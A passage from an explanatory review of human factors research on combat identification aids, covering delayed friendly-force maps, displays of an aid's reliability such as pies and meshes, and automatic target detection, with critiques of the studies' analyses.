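Bryant and Smith's own experiments are much less encouraging about what happens when people learn of a device's weakness. They compared the rifle interrogator with blue-force tracking, which shows the positions of friendly forces on a map. The US Army has used such maps in vehicles, which find their positions by satellite and share them over a communications network. Bryant and Smith simulated a handheld version for infantry. A volunteer guarding a checkpoint could press a key to see a plan of the area, with blue dots for friendly soldiers.

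In the first experiment, both devices worked perfectly and helped about equally. The volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends with either device than with none.

The second experiment used only the map. It began with 24 volunteers, and the researchers discarded the data of one who performed poorly throughout. The map was up to date in the first and last of the four blocks. In the second and third, it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier, but nobody told the volunteers about the delay until the third. The volunteers shot more than 90 percent of the enemies in every block, but they fired on far more friends when the map was delayed.

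| Comparison | Change in the share of friends fired on |
|---|---|
| Rifle interrogator instead of no aid | down 8 or 9 points |
| Up-to-date map instead of no aid | down about 8 points |
| Delayed map, no warning, instead of up-to-date map | up about 16 to 19 points |
| Delayed map, with warning, instead of up-to-date map | up about 17 to 20 points |

*Changes are in percentage points. Bryant and Smith show the rates themselves in charts, and these estimates follow from the error variances and p-values in their text.*

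Bryant and Smith concluded that imperfect operation could sharply reduce or even eliminate the benefit of such devices. In the table, the harm from the delay was about twice the benefit of the map, so a map ten seconds late may be more dangerous than no map. This comparison is between two experiments with different volunteers, and a proper test would include a block with no aid alongside the blocks with a delayed map.

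The warning made almost no difference. Performance was about one point worse in the delayed block with the warning than in the one without it. With only 23 people, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about eight points, but even that would have undone only about half of the damage.

The order of the blocks is a flaw, because every volunteer experienced the unannounced delay first. Some may have worked out that the map ran late before they were warned, and so learned little from the warning. Others may have settled into a way of using the map that they did not revise. Testing a separate group that was warned from the start would have shown the warning's effect more clearly.

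The researchers also found no significant change in d′ and described the effect of the delay as a stronger tendency to shoot. But people who shoot as many enemies as before and many more friends are telling the two apart less well, so d′ should fall. For instance, a rise in false alarms from 5 to 20 percent lowers d′ by 0.8 if hits stay the same. Scores varied so much that 0.8 was about the smallest drop the experiment could detect. The volunteers probably did become worse at telling friends from enemies.

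### Why a number helped and a warning did not

When the map is up to date, a figure with no dot where he stands must be an enemy, and the user can fire without looking closely at his uniform. A person walks about 14 metres in ten seconds, so the delayed map shows a friend who has just come into view at a position he has already left. A user who still assumes that anyone without a dot is an enemy will shoot that friend.

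The delay led to many more shots at friends but had little effect on shots at enemies. This may be because the delay could make a user spare an enemy only if the enemy appeared where a friend had stood ten seconds earlier. That should have been rare, since the simulation sent figures through one at a time.

Users can turn a known probability directly into a decision rule. Someone who learns that "unknown" is 80 percent reliable can decide, before the first target appears, to shoot more readily whenever that message appears. A known delay does not provide such a rule, because the user still does not know where the friend is now. For each new figure, he would have to estimate which way the friend was walking and how fast. Without that estimate, he knows only that a walking friend is within about 14 metres of the dot, an area of roughly 600 square metres.

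He could also wait ten seconds, after which the map will show whether a friend was standing where he saw the figure. A commander planning the next hour could use this accurate record of the recent past, but a sentry with an armed man walking towards him may not have time to wait.

This explains why the volunteers could not make good use of a late map, but not why they failed to ignore it. They could still see the figure's weapon and uniform, whether he walked upright or crouched, and whether he was aiming his rifle. If they had gone back to judging by these cues alone, they should have done about as badly as people with no aid, some eight points worse than with an up-to-date map. Instead, they showed about twice as large a drop. Apparently they kept treating an empty spot on the map as a sign of an enemy, even after they learned that the map was ten seconds late. They had to work out for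 themselves that a missing dot now meant very little.

If so, the wording of the warning may have mattered as much as the type of fault. With equal numbers of friends and enemies on the move, a figure with no dot beside him on a late map is about as likely to be a friend as an enemy. Bryant and Smith could have given the volunteers this 50 percent figure, much like the reliability figure in the Toronto experiment. An experiment could tell one group the length of the delay and another the 50 percent figure, then compare how many friends each group shot.

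Bryant and Smith chose a ten-second delay because earlier exercises had treated updates within about ten seconds as timely, but they noted that real tracking systems typically lagged by several minutes. A soldier on foot can cover a few hundred metres in that time. The volunteers also had nothing to do except watch for figures and check the map. Bryant later studied the effect of a second task in *Combat Identification Decision Making* (2010).

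### When the soldier's own cues become less reliable

A soldier weighs the aid's message against what he can see, and that evidence also varies in quality. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) tested how volunteers without an aid responded when the usual signs of friend and enemy became less dependable. Friends normally wore Canadian camouflage, carried C7 rifles and moved away from the shooter, while enemies wore olive, carried AK-47s and moved towards him. A fourth cue was whether the figure paused.

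In the first block, all ten friends and all ten enemies had the standard features. In each of the next eight blocks, two of the friends or two of the enemies had one feature that normally belonged to the other side. The last block repeated the first. Bryant and Smith report 30 volunteers, although their statistics imply that they analysed 24.

The volunteers shot more than 80 percent of the enemies in every block and between 15 and 25 percent of the friends. Their hit rate varied somewhat with the changes in the figures, but their false alarm rate and d′ did not change significantly. Bryant's summary of the project, from a few months earlier, had reported more false alarms when friends had a conspicuous enemy feature, but the full analysis does not support that.

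Bias shifted slightly, and Bryant and Smith took this as a sign that volunteers had adapted, becoming readier to shoot when some enemies looked like friends and more reluctant when some friends looked like enemies. They probably have the direction wrong. Their description of c, the measure of bias, has the opposite sign to their formula, as it does in their later paper. The jump in false alarms in the delay experiment supports their description, but the errors in this experiment fit the formula. When two of the friends moved towards the shooter, c was negative, which Bryant and Smith interpreted as a tendency to hold fire. Yet volunteers shot more enemies in that block than in the first one, and slightly more friends as well.

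With the sign corrected, people could have produced such shifts without adapting. A shooter who goes mainly by uniform might fire at 90 percent of enemies and 20 percent of friends. If two enemies in ten then appear in Canadian camouflage, and he fires at them as rarely as he fires at friends, his hit rate drops to 76 percent and his c moves from −0.22 to +0.07. He looks more cautious, but he is judging figures exactly as before. The actual shifts were small, and bias in the altered blocks did not differ significantly from bias in the first, so there is no good evidence that the volunteers adjusted to the less reliable cues. They had little chance to, since only two figures in twenty were unusual and a different feature changed in each block.

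This matters for disclosure because the right response to a reliability figure depends on how well the user can identify targets without the aid. For an "unknown" that is 80 percent reliable, the earlier ideal c of −0.92 assumed a d′ of 1.5. If the enemy starts wearing uniforms similar to friendly ones and the soldier's d′ falls to 1.0, the ideal c becomes −1.39, meaning he should rely more on the aid. A change in what the enemy wears is easier to miss than a pair of dark goggles. A soldier who does not realise his own judgement has become less accurate will rely too little on the aid, even if he knows its reliability exactly.

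## Showing reliability during the engagement, 2009 to 2011 and later tests

A reliability figure from a briefing goes out of date when the soldier moves into a different mix of people, and he has to remember it during his other tasks. A figure shown on the aid could change with the conditions and would be in view when he decides whether to fire. It could have corrected the estimate of the soldier in the earlier example, who used an outdated figure in a new area and fired at more than twice as many friends as he should have.

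Someone still has to supply the reliability figure. A radio network might report how many friendly transponders are working, but the mix of targets would still be an intelligence estimate. A wrong figure would probably do more harm on a better-designed display, because more users would act on it.

### A pie chart and a mesh

Bryant reports that the Toronto team proposed three designs. One was a graphic element that degraded and dimmed as reliability fell. The other two showed reliability as a proportion, one continuously and the other in separate segments. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested the degrading element and the continuous proportion in two laboratory experiments, published in *Beyond Identity* (2011). They used a random mesh for the degrading element and a pie chart for the proportion.

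They also varied where the reliability appeared. An integrated display shows identity and reliability in one graphic element, while a separated display shows them in two. This gives four displays.

| Display | When reliability is high | When reliability is low |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated pie | The identity signal is itself a pie, mostly filled | The same signal, with a smaller slice filled |
| Separated pie | A plain identity signal, and a mostly filled pie | The same plain signal, and a pie with a smaller slice filled |
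| Integrated mesh | The identity signal is itself a mesh, full and bright | The same signal, broken up and dim |
| Separated mesh | A plain identity signal, and a full, bright mesh | The same plain signal, and a broken, dim mesh |

Most people already know how to read the pie, since three quarters of a circle means 75 percent. The mesh has no familiar scale, so a user has to learn what each density stands for or settle for a rough sense of whether reliability is higher or lower.

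In the first experiment, participants in a simulation decided which figures to engage. In the second, they judged still scenes shown briefly, with viewing time treated as a form of workload. The researchers measured reliance as they had in the disclosure study and analysed sensitivity separately.

Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated displays than with the separated ones. They also had higher sensitivity with the mesh than with the pie, although in the second experiment this was true only when reliability was lower. The recommendation to use an integrated mesh combines these findings about reliance and sensitivity, which need different explanations.

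### Better reliance and better sensitivity

The two benefits would affect the shooter from the earlier examples differently. He meets 100 friends and 100 enemies, considers both errors equally bad, and has an aid whose "unknown" is 80 percent reliable. At first he moves his threshold only half as far as he should. The rise in d′ from 1.5 to 1.8 is invented for illustration.

| | d′ | c | Friends fired at | Enemies let go | Total errors |
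|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | −0.46 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Ideal reliance | 1.5 | −0.92 | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Better sensitivity | 1.8 | −0.46 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Both | 1.8 | −0.77 | 11 | 5 | 16 |

Perfecting the soldier's reliance on the aid prevents two errors overall but leads him to fire at four more friends. Better sensitivity reduces both friendly fire and missed enemies. An army that buys the aid mainly to prevent friendly fire might care more about the mesh than about integration, at least when the aid is good and soldiers use it too little. With a poor aid that soldiers trust too much, better reliance would mean holding fire more often, which would also reduce friendly fire.

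Integration probably helps because the user cannot see the identity signal without also seeing its reliability. With a separated display, a hurried user can read "unknown" and fire without checking the reliability. Suppose an aid's reliability moves between 50 and 80 percent, and the shooter checks it on only half of the trials and otherwise acts as though it were 67 percent. He would fire at 31 percent of unrecognised friends at the lower level and 48 percent at the higher one, instead of the ideal 23 and 57 percent. His adjustment would be half of what it should be, which would look like sluggish beta in the results, even though he follows the displayed reliability perfectly whenever he reads it.

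Human factors researchers use the term "proximity compatibility" for the principle that information people have to combine mentally should be close together on a display, ideally in one object. The principle fits this task well because "unknown" and "80 percent" are useful only together.

The effect of the mesh on sensitivity is more puzzling. At a given reliability, all targets that produce the same message come with the same display, whether they are friends or enemies. The mesh can't help a participant tell them apart, so any rise in d′ among those targets has to come from better use of his own eyes. Pooling data from several levels of reliability could also raise d′, because a fuller mesh would then go with a larger share of enemies, but that can't explain a difference found at lower reliability alone.

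A mesh could plausibly help people see better in two ways. People may take in a texture faster than the size of a slice, which would leave more time to look at the target. Or, because a broken, dim mesh looks like a failing signal, it may prompt the user to go back and look harder at the uniform and weapon.

If speed explains the mesh's benefit, the mesh should help at every level of reliability, and most when scenes are brief. If it works as a prompt, it should help mainly when reliability is low. The second experiment fits the prompt explanation better, but supports it only weakly, because d′ is harder to measure when "unknown" is more reliable. Fewer of the unrecognised targets are then friends, so the false alarm rate is estimated from fewer trials, and noise could hide a real benefit. Recording where participants look would be a more direct test, because a dim mesh should lengthen their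 gaze at the target if it works as a prompt.

Bryant acknowledged that researchers did not know exactly how soldiers combine cues, which made it harder to predict how soldiers would use a support system. For example, the team designed the mesh to give people information about the aid, but its clearest effect was on how well they judged the target.

### Degraded symbols before the mesh

Before the Toronto work, Finger and Bisantz (2002) tested degraded symbols as a way to show uncertainty in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*. The symbols represented radar contacts that could be hostile or friendly. To check whether people could read them, Finger and Bisantz first had participants sort, order and rank icons from five sets, each designed to show different levels of uncertainty. Participants did this successfully, and Finger and Bisantz then used three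 of the sets in a decision task on a simulated radar screen.

Participants in that task decided whether each contact was hostile or friendly. Some saw only degraded icons, some saw intact icons with a numerical probability, and some saw degraded icons with the probability. Those who saw only degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a defence research review by Chung and Wark (2016), suggests that adding the number may have overloaded people. It also describes the degraded icons as significantly better in general, which is more than Finger and Bisantz's own summary supports.

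The result was encouraging for anyone designing a mesh, but in one important way the task was easier than that of a soldier with a transponder aid. The icon showed participants how likely it was that a particular contact was friendly, which is aid confidence in the sense used here. It was their main evidence about identity, so they had to read it and act on it. The soldier has to read the reliability of a message and then combine it with what he can see of the man in front of him, which people can do poorly even if they read a degraded symbol well.

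Two later studies that are sometimes grouped with this one did not involve friendly and hostile forces. In *Displaying uncertainty*, Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) ran three experiments in which people made simulated stock purchases based on probabilities shown as blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference, but people performed better when the display divided the range of probabilities into finer steps.

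In a fourth experiment, participants drew curves to show how well each icon, phrase or number fitted different probabilities. The curves were similar across people and formats, so a blurred icon seems to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. This consistency matters for a mesh, which has no printed scale. The finding about finer steps also gives some support to continuous displays over segmented ones, although fine steps help only if users can tell them apart. Users may not need to distinguish very close steps, since the earlier shooter made less than one extra error in 200 targets by treating a 67 percent aid and an 80 percent aid as the same. The difference between 50 and 80 percent matters much more.

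Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used a missile defence game. Players decided whether to destroy moving objects before they reached a city, and the objects were either missiles or harmless birds and planes. The displays differed in what the icon showed:

- the most likely type of object, as a solid icon
- the most likely type, with a more or less transparent icon to show the uncertainty
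- the probability that the object was a missile, also as transparency

In a fourth condition, players could switch between the other three. Each condition came with or without a numerical label. Players who could switch performed best, and the labels had little effect.

When players in the game could see the probabilities, whether as transparency or as numbers, they also fired at objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Under the Toronto measures, this would count as a shift in bias, and it suggests that showing people uncertainty does not necessarily make them more cautious. The change could be sensible in a missile defence game, where one missile that gets through may be a disaster, but a rifleman who responded in the same way would fire sooner at people who were more likely to be friends.

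Maps are a closer parallel to the mesh than either of these. Chung and Wark describe a 2000 study in which Leitner and Buttenfield used texture on a map to show how certain the data were, with finer texture for more certain areas. Participants chose wetland sites for a conservation area and an airport. Texture improved their choices for the conservation area, which was the easy decision, but not for the airport. Varying the lightness had the same effect. Neither slowed people down noticeably, which fits the idea that people can take in a texture without stopping to interpret it.

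### The drawback of a fading signal

Chung and Wark divide displays of uncertainty into intrinsic ones, which change the look of the symbol, and extrinsic ones, which add something beside it, such as an error bar. This is close to the distinction between integrated and separated displays. Extrinsic displays risk adding clutter, while intrinsic ones risk obscuring the information they are supposed to qualify.

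The second risk is serious for a combat aid because an integrated mesh is hardest to see when reliability is low, which is also when the user most needs to notice the warning. In poor light or bright sun, the user might mistake a faint "unknown" for no answer or a failed device. Gardony, Whitig and Okano raised this problem in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024), when they designed a display for US soldiers. They decided against degrading the box that marks a target because that could make the box harder to see.

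They also cite work by MacEachren and colleagues, who asked people how intuitive they found various ways of showing uncertainty. People rated fuzziness the most intuitive and transparency the least. The Toronto mesh degraded and dimmed as reliability fell, so it combined methods similar to the highest and lowest rated. A mesh that broke up but stayed bright might keep the benefit and avoid some of the risk. However, ratings are a poor guide to performance. Chung and Wark mention map users who preferred colour saturation even though it worked badly.

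### Five formats and no difference

*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) most directly challenges the idea that format matters. Participants looked at random images of dots and judged whether blue or orange was dominant, either alone or with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. The aid gave its verdict and indicated how strong the evidence was. Three experiments tested five formats for this indication: a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression of confidence, and a verbal expression combined with a visual one.

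Performance was similar with all five and well below the ideal, at about the level that some of the least efficient models of joint decision making predict.

Such models can leave considerable room for improvement, as a rough calculation shows. Someone with a d′ of 1.5 gets about 77 percent of the images right alone. He would get 93 percent right if he always followed the aid, and about 95 percent if he combined his own impression with a graded signal from the aid in the best way. If he tossed a coin whenever he and the aid disagreed, he would get only 85 percent. With that much to gain, a substantial benefit from any format should have been detectable.

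The likelihood ratio result is the most informative of the five. To apply Bayes' rule, users need only this number from the aid, which they multiply by their own odds. Yet people did no better with the ratio than with a confidence rating. This suggests that they have more trouble combining two sources of evidence than understanding the aid's message.

Whether this applies to the Toronto displays depends on the effect. Bartlett and McCarley's aid gave an opinion on every image and was right 93 percent of the time, so a user could do very well by following it. When a transponder aid responds "unknown", the user has to judge much more by eye. Bartlett and McCarley's cues also described the evidence in a single image, whereas the pie and the mesh showed how often a type of message is right. Their participants did not have to watch a street or worry about shooting a friend.

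More importantly, the study compared five ways of expressing the aid's certainty and did not test whether it helps to put that certainty in the same object as the verdict. It is therefore only weak evidence against the finding on integration, which may depend on whether people look at the reliability at all. It gives more reason to doubt that replacing a pie with a mesh will improve how people weigh an aid's advice, and the stock purchase experiments support that doubt. The mesh could still improve sensitivity in a different way, by getting people to look at the target again. An experiment using dots on a screen would not show this if participants were already looking at the dots as hard as they could.

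### Soldiers with a live threat estimate

Gardony and colleagues came closer to the original task, testing 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analysing data from 29 of them. On each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the participant along an urban corridor, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to identify him as friendly or enemy by his camouflage, which was either a clear pattern or a blend of the two sides' patterns, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

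A box always surrounded the walking figure. In one block of trials, the box appeared alone. In the other two, the box came with a threat estimate, shown as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots. An empty bar meant "100% friendly" and a full one "100% enemy", so both versions combined identity and certainty in a single element. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

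The researchers had predicted that the estimates would improve accuracy and that the dots would help most, since people often understand "8 out of 10" more easily than a percentage. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. Camouflage and distance affected errors far more. Participants made errors on 27 percent of the clear patterns and 48 percent of the most blended ones, which is close to guessing.

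The displays did seem to matter for clear patterns on figures that started far away.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Box alone | 10% | 34% |
| 50 metres | Bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 metres | Ten dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 metres | Box alone | 18% | 38% |
| 75 metres | Bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 metres | Ten dots | 33% | 37% |

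*Estimates for figures in unblended camouflage, from the statistical model of Gardony and colleagues.*

When shown the box alone, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" and were usually right when they did. When shown either estimate, they were no longer cautious about the far figures. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the target was hard to see, and so departed from a habit of avoiding friendly fire.

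In the table, "enemy" answers about far figures were wrong about twice as often with an estimate as without one, while "friendly" answers got no better. If half of these figures were enemies, as the design implies, soldiers with the box alone called about 10 percent of far friends enemies, compared with about 29 percent with the dots and 39 percent with the bar. With an estimate they also recognised more of the enemies, around 60 percent instead of about 45, but this does not make up for the extra false alarms. On these numbers, soldiers given an estimate were less cautious and worse at telling friend from enemy.

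With 29 people, the estimates are uncertain, and the likely ranges for the box and the dots overlap. The range printed for wrong "enemy" answers with the bar, 1 to 22 percent, does not contain the estimate of 39 percent and is presumably a misprint. The harm may be smaller than it looks, but there is no sign of a benefit at that distance.

The soldiers may have had this problem because they answered too quickly. They earned points on screen, and a figure could occasionally shoot or vanish, which encouraged them to be quick. They answered after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the team's previous study. A man walking briskly covers only five or six metres in 3.3 seconds, so the soldiers made most of their decisions while the estimate was still poor. It would have become more accurate if they had waited.

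Soldiers should rely more on an aid when their own view is worse, provided the aid is as accurate as before. Here the aid was also less accurate at a distance, and the display was meant to show this. A half-filled bar should not have changed the soldier's threshold. If soldiers instead took any filling beyond the middle to mean "enemy", they were using the direction of the estimate and neglecting its strength, even though the integrated format showed both in one object.

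Chung and Wark describe an air defence experiment by Riveiro and colleagues (2014) in which 22 experienced air traffic operators identified and prioritised targets from a set of 119. Half of the operators had displays that showed uncertainty, with semi-transparent circles for uncertain positions and lines of varying thickness for the accuracy of values such as altitude. They needed significantly fewer attempts than the other half to reach a final identification, and they identified more hostile and suspect targets. Identifying more of these targets is an improvement only if they did not also call more harmless aircraft hostile. The graphics also showed which measurements were uncertain, so an operator could tell what to check next, whereas a soldier given a threat estimate has to work out why it is uncertain.

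### Whether the integrated mesh has been replicated

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison of pie and mesh displays, integrated and separated, with a transponder aid. The closest to a replication is Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson's own second experiment, which used still scenes instead of a simulation. Integrated displays still had an advantage, but the mesh had one over the pie only at lower reliability.

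Integration is the safer of the two recommendations. It has a simple explanation, it held up in two fairly different tasks, and Bartlett and McCarley's results do not contradict it. Gardony and colleagues show its limits, since a single object can ensure that people see how certain an aid is, but not that they act on it sensibly.

The case for the mesh is weaker. Earlier work shows that people can read degraded icons, and the icons worked at least as well as numbers in Finger and Bisantz's task. But the explanation for why a mesh should help soldiers judge the target is still a guess. The mesh also tends to fade when reliability is low, which could be dangerous outside a laboratory.

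A replication in which everyone used both displays would need only about 34 participants for a good chance of detecting a gain from a mesh, assuming the mesh raised d′ by 0.3 on average and the gain had a standard deviation of 0.6 between people. It should include a mesh that breaks up without dimming, and a group that has no display and hears the reliability in a briefing. Without the briefing group, comparing four displays cannot show whether any of them is better than telling people the number.

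## Aids that detect targets by themselves, 2009 to 2021

Automatic target detection software searches a camera, radar or sonar image for anything that resembles a target and marks what it finds, usually with a box. Unlike a transponder aid, which can recognise only friends who carry the right equipment, it needs nothing from the target, so a flat battery in a friend's transponder no longer matters. However, both of the aid's messages become doubtful, because a box may surround a rock or a house, and a real target may have no box.

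The software scores each part of the image and marks any part that scores above a threshold. The designer can lower the threshold to miss fewer targets, but the software will then produce more false alarms. The software can also turn the score into a confidence figure for each target.

### Confidence and reputation

Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, tested whether people use an aid's stated confidence. The analysis covered 106 students, 80 of whom had an aid. The students viewed each simulated radar image for one second and decided whether an enemy soldier or vehicle was present. After the image disappeared, the aid either gave no advice or displayed a message that a target "could be present", with 25, 50 or 75 percent confidence. These figures were accurate, because the percentage of images containing a target matched the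 stated confidence at each level.

Half of the aided students read that their aid, "Super Contrast Detector", came from a top military research firm and was in use in the Middle East. The others read that theirs, "Contrast Detector", came from a small technical college and did not meet military standards. The two aids performed identically.

Students followed the aid's advice more often when its confidence rating was higher. They reported a target in 36 percent of images at the lowest rating, 54 percent at the middle rating and 75 percent at the highest. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, by Spain and Bliss, describes a smaller version of the experiment with 41 students and gives the false alarm rates for clear and poor images.

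| Images without a target | No advice | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: students reported a target | 36% | 26% | 40% | 63% |
| Poor: students reported a target | 57% | 41% | 58% | 81% |

Poor images raised false alarms at every level, but the gap between the lowest and highest ratings grew only from 37 points to 40. Poor images did strengthen the effect of the aid's reputation. At 75 percent confidence, students reported a target in about 85 percent of the poor images with the "expert" aid and 74 percent with the "novice" one. On clear images, the description made no detectable difference. The dissertation reports a similar pattern.

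Spain used the wrong standard for this task, assuming that students should report a target exactly as often as the stated confidence. By that standard, students with the expert aid relied on it too much when they reported a target in 82 percent of the poor images rated at 75 percent confidence. But students gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each error. Someone who could see nothing should therefore have always answered "present" at 75 percent confidence and never at 25 percent, because those answers would be right three times in four.

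The students could see almost nothing in the poor images, where their d′ was close to zero. At that level, a person who matches a 75 percent rating by reporting a target 75 percent of the time is right about 63 percent of the time, while a person who reports one 82 percent of the time is right about 66 percent of the time. The supposedly over-reliant students were therefore closer to the best response than if they had matched the rating. Their mistake was on poor images rated at 25 percent, where they reported a target 41 percent of the time.

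On the clear images, sensitivity (d′) averaged about 0.6. An ideal user with that sensitivity would have shifted the response criterion, c, by roughly 3.5 between the lowest and highest ratings, but the students shifted it by only 0.8. This is an extreme case of sluggish beta, even though the students saw an accurate number with every piece of advice and learned the right answer afterwards.

One reason may be that students misread the low rating. If half of all images contain a target, a 50 percent rating gives no information, while a 25 percent rating is as good a sign of an empty image as a 75 percent rating is of a target. Yet students gave the 25 percent advice the lowest average trust score, 2.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the 50 percent advice and 3.1 for the 75 percent advice. Many said they thought the aid was wrong when its confidence was low. They seem to have taken "25 percent"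 as a measure of the aid's ability instead of as evidence about the image.

Spain suggested replacing "25 percent confident that a target is present" with "75 percent confident that no target is present", but noted that people also handle negative statements badly. No participant in the experiment saw the alternative wording.

Spain also found that the aid did not improve sensitivity, with an average d′ of 0.29 for aided students and 0.31 for unaided ones. This is little evidence about whether the ratings were useful, because the averages appear to come from d′ values calculated separately at each rating, and a rating cannot help anyone tell apart images that share it. Any benefit from the ratings would show up in the total number of correct answers.

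### A box that hints at identity

The Toronto researchers who had studied transponder aids also turned to detection software. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had soldiers find and identify human figures in a simulator, by day and by night. The aid marked figures without showing whether they were friendly or hostile, but in some conditions it detected one side more often than the other.

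An aid like this provides information about identity that its display does not show. Suppose it marks 80 percent of enemies and 40 percent of friends, and the soldier meets 100 of each. The boxes surround 80 enemies and 40 friends, so a marked figure is an enemy two times in three. Among the unmarked figures, only 20 in 80 are enemies. The shooter from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.5 and equal costs for both errors, should fire readily at marked figures, with a c of −0.46, and cautiously at unmarked ones, with a c of +0.73. He can set these criteria only if he knows the aid's bias. If he does set them, he makes about 38 errors in 200 encounters, compared with 45 if he treats the box as neutral.

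The aid helped soldiers find figures, especially at night. Their readiness to call a marked figure hostile shifted with the aid's bias, but less than it should have. Hollands told the technology magazine Motherboard that participants who knew the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it, and that detection was much better with the aid than without it, whichever way the aid was biased.

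The simulator surrounded the soldier with screens, and the yellow boxes appeared inside the sight of a modified rifle. According to Motherboard, the researchers told soldiers beforehand how reliable the aid was, usually between 50 and 100 percent, and how likely it was to detect one kind of person compared with another. Buyers of a real system might not be told this much. Jamieson said developers do not like to reveal how reliable their products are, because the information is sensitive. He argued that money spent on perfecting the software might be better spent on explaining its reliability to soldiers.

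A soldier is right to follow the aid's bias only if its bias in use matches what he was told. Software that finds enemies more easily because of their dark uniforms could lose that bias, or reverse it, if the enemy changes clothes. A soldier who had learned to treat a box as a sign of an enemy would then fire too readily at friends the aid had boxed. An aid with no bias would be safer in this respect, but its boxes would not help him distinguish friends from enemies.

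### False alarms and misses

In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tried to find out for the US Army how reliable an aid that marks targets must be before it helps at all. Augmented reality lays computer graphics over the user's view of the world. In a simulation of this, 140 students and online workers searched pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank. Six aids, used one at a time, placed tank icons in the scene with reliability between 25 and 100 percent. Participants knew that some aids were better than others but had to judge for themselves how good each was.

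One group's aids made only misses, leaving some tanks without an icon, while the other group's made only false alarms, placing icons over houses. The misses did not reduce accuracy even at 25 percent reliability, because participants searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. With false alarms, even a small loss of reliability led people to overlook more tanks than they did without an aid, and distance made this worse. People whose aids made false alarms were more than four times as likely as the other group to overlook a tank and twice as likely to click on something else.

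As false alarms increased, participants spent less time on each picture and reported less mental effort, which suggests they gave up. Soldiers might try harder than online workers paid three dollars, but Monfort and colleagues doubted that anyone could keep up the effort for long. The two groups had similar trust scores, so participants seem not to have noticed how much more the false alarms were hurting them.

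The comparison is flawed because the two groups searched for different numbers of tanks. The experimenters counted marked houses as "targets" when they calculated reliability, and each aid had 36 targets. At 25 percent reliability, the group whose aid missed tanks was looking for 36 tanks, 9 of which had icons. The group whose aid gave false alarms was looking for 9 tanks, all with icons, among 27 marked houses. People tend to overlook rare things more often, so the shortage of tanks may have caused some of the extra misses.

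The two kinds of aid also differed in how often an icon was right. In the group with misses, an icon was always right, like the "friend" message of a transponder aid, and only its absence was ambiguous. In the group with false alarms, an aid with a nominal reliability of 70 percent placed 25 icons on tanks and 11 on houses, so 69 percent of its icons were right. Users told only that both aids were "70 percent reliable" would have learned very little about how to treat an icon.

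Monfort and colleagues concluded that no single level of reliability is enough for every situation. They also warned against letting soldiers set the software's threshold freely. A missed enemy can be fatal, so soldiers may choose a low threshold that fills the view with false alarms and end up missing more enemies than before.

In 2020, psychologists at the US Army Research Laboratory recommended a different kind of marking in DSIAC Journal, a defence research quarterly. They wanted the target itself to glow softly and brighten gradually as the software's confidence that it was a threat rose. They argued that a box that flipped between red and green whenever the software changed its classification would distract the soldier, and that a percentage beside the box would add to what the soldier had to read. They cited earlier work in which soft highlights drew less attention away from unmarked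 targets than hard-edged ones did. They suggested yellow as a starting colour, partly because the Toronto experiments had used it, but noted that those experiments took place indoors.

The proposal agrees with the Toronto finding in favour of integrated displays, but it is based on a reading of the literature, not on a test of the glow with soldiers. The glow may also have to convey too much, because the psychologists wanted it to show the target's identity, the software's certainty and the target's priority. If brightness shows all three, a faint glow could mean either that the man is probably harmless or that the software is uncertain. Spain's students confused these two meanings even when they were shown a number.

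The psychologists also recommended that tests of such aids include targets the software misses, harmless people it marks as threats, and people whose status changes, such as a man who draws a hidden weapon. Without these cases, almost any highlight would look good in an experiment.

### Telling users the false alarm rate

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gave two groups the same aid for finding naval mines and told only one group about the aid's errors, which none of the experiments above did. Sonar operators must distinguish mines from rocks of a similar size. A missed mine can sink a ship, so navies usually set the software's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

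Seventy university students with no experience of sonar looked at images of the seafloor, half of which contained an artificial mine, and either clicked on the mine or answered "no mine". Each student did two blocks of 50 images alone and two blocks of 100 with the aid, which drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. After a training block, they received no feedback on their answers.

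The software wrongly marked 12 percent of the images without a mine in one aided block and 24 percent in the other. Knocton and colleagues adjusted the misses so that the aid was right on 83 percent of all images and had a d′ of 2.00 in both blocks, and only its bias changed. Every student learned that the aid was imperfect and saw examples of its errors, but only half were told the false alarm rate before each block.

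The informed students trusted the aid more. Neither group's trust differed significantly between the two false alarm rates, so the results don't support the paper's closing remark that false alarms reduced the uninformed students' trust. The uninformed students became more willing to answer "mine" when the aid marked more images, and their bias score fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed students' score fell only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.09.

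Knowing the rate did not help students find mines. They were right on 81 percent of images with the aid at the lower rate and 82 percent at the higher, compared with 84 percent in their second block without it. Practice may explain part of the gap, because they did some of the aided trials before that block. Still, the aid alone was right 83 percent of the time, so students using the aid did no better than the students or the aid alone.

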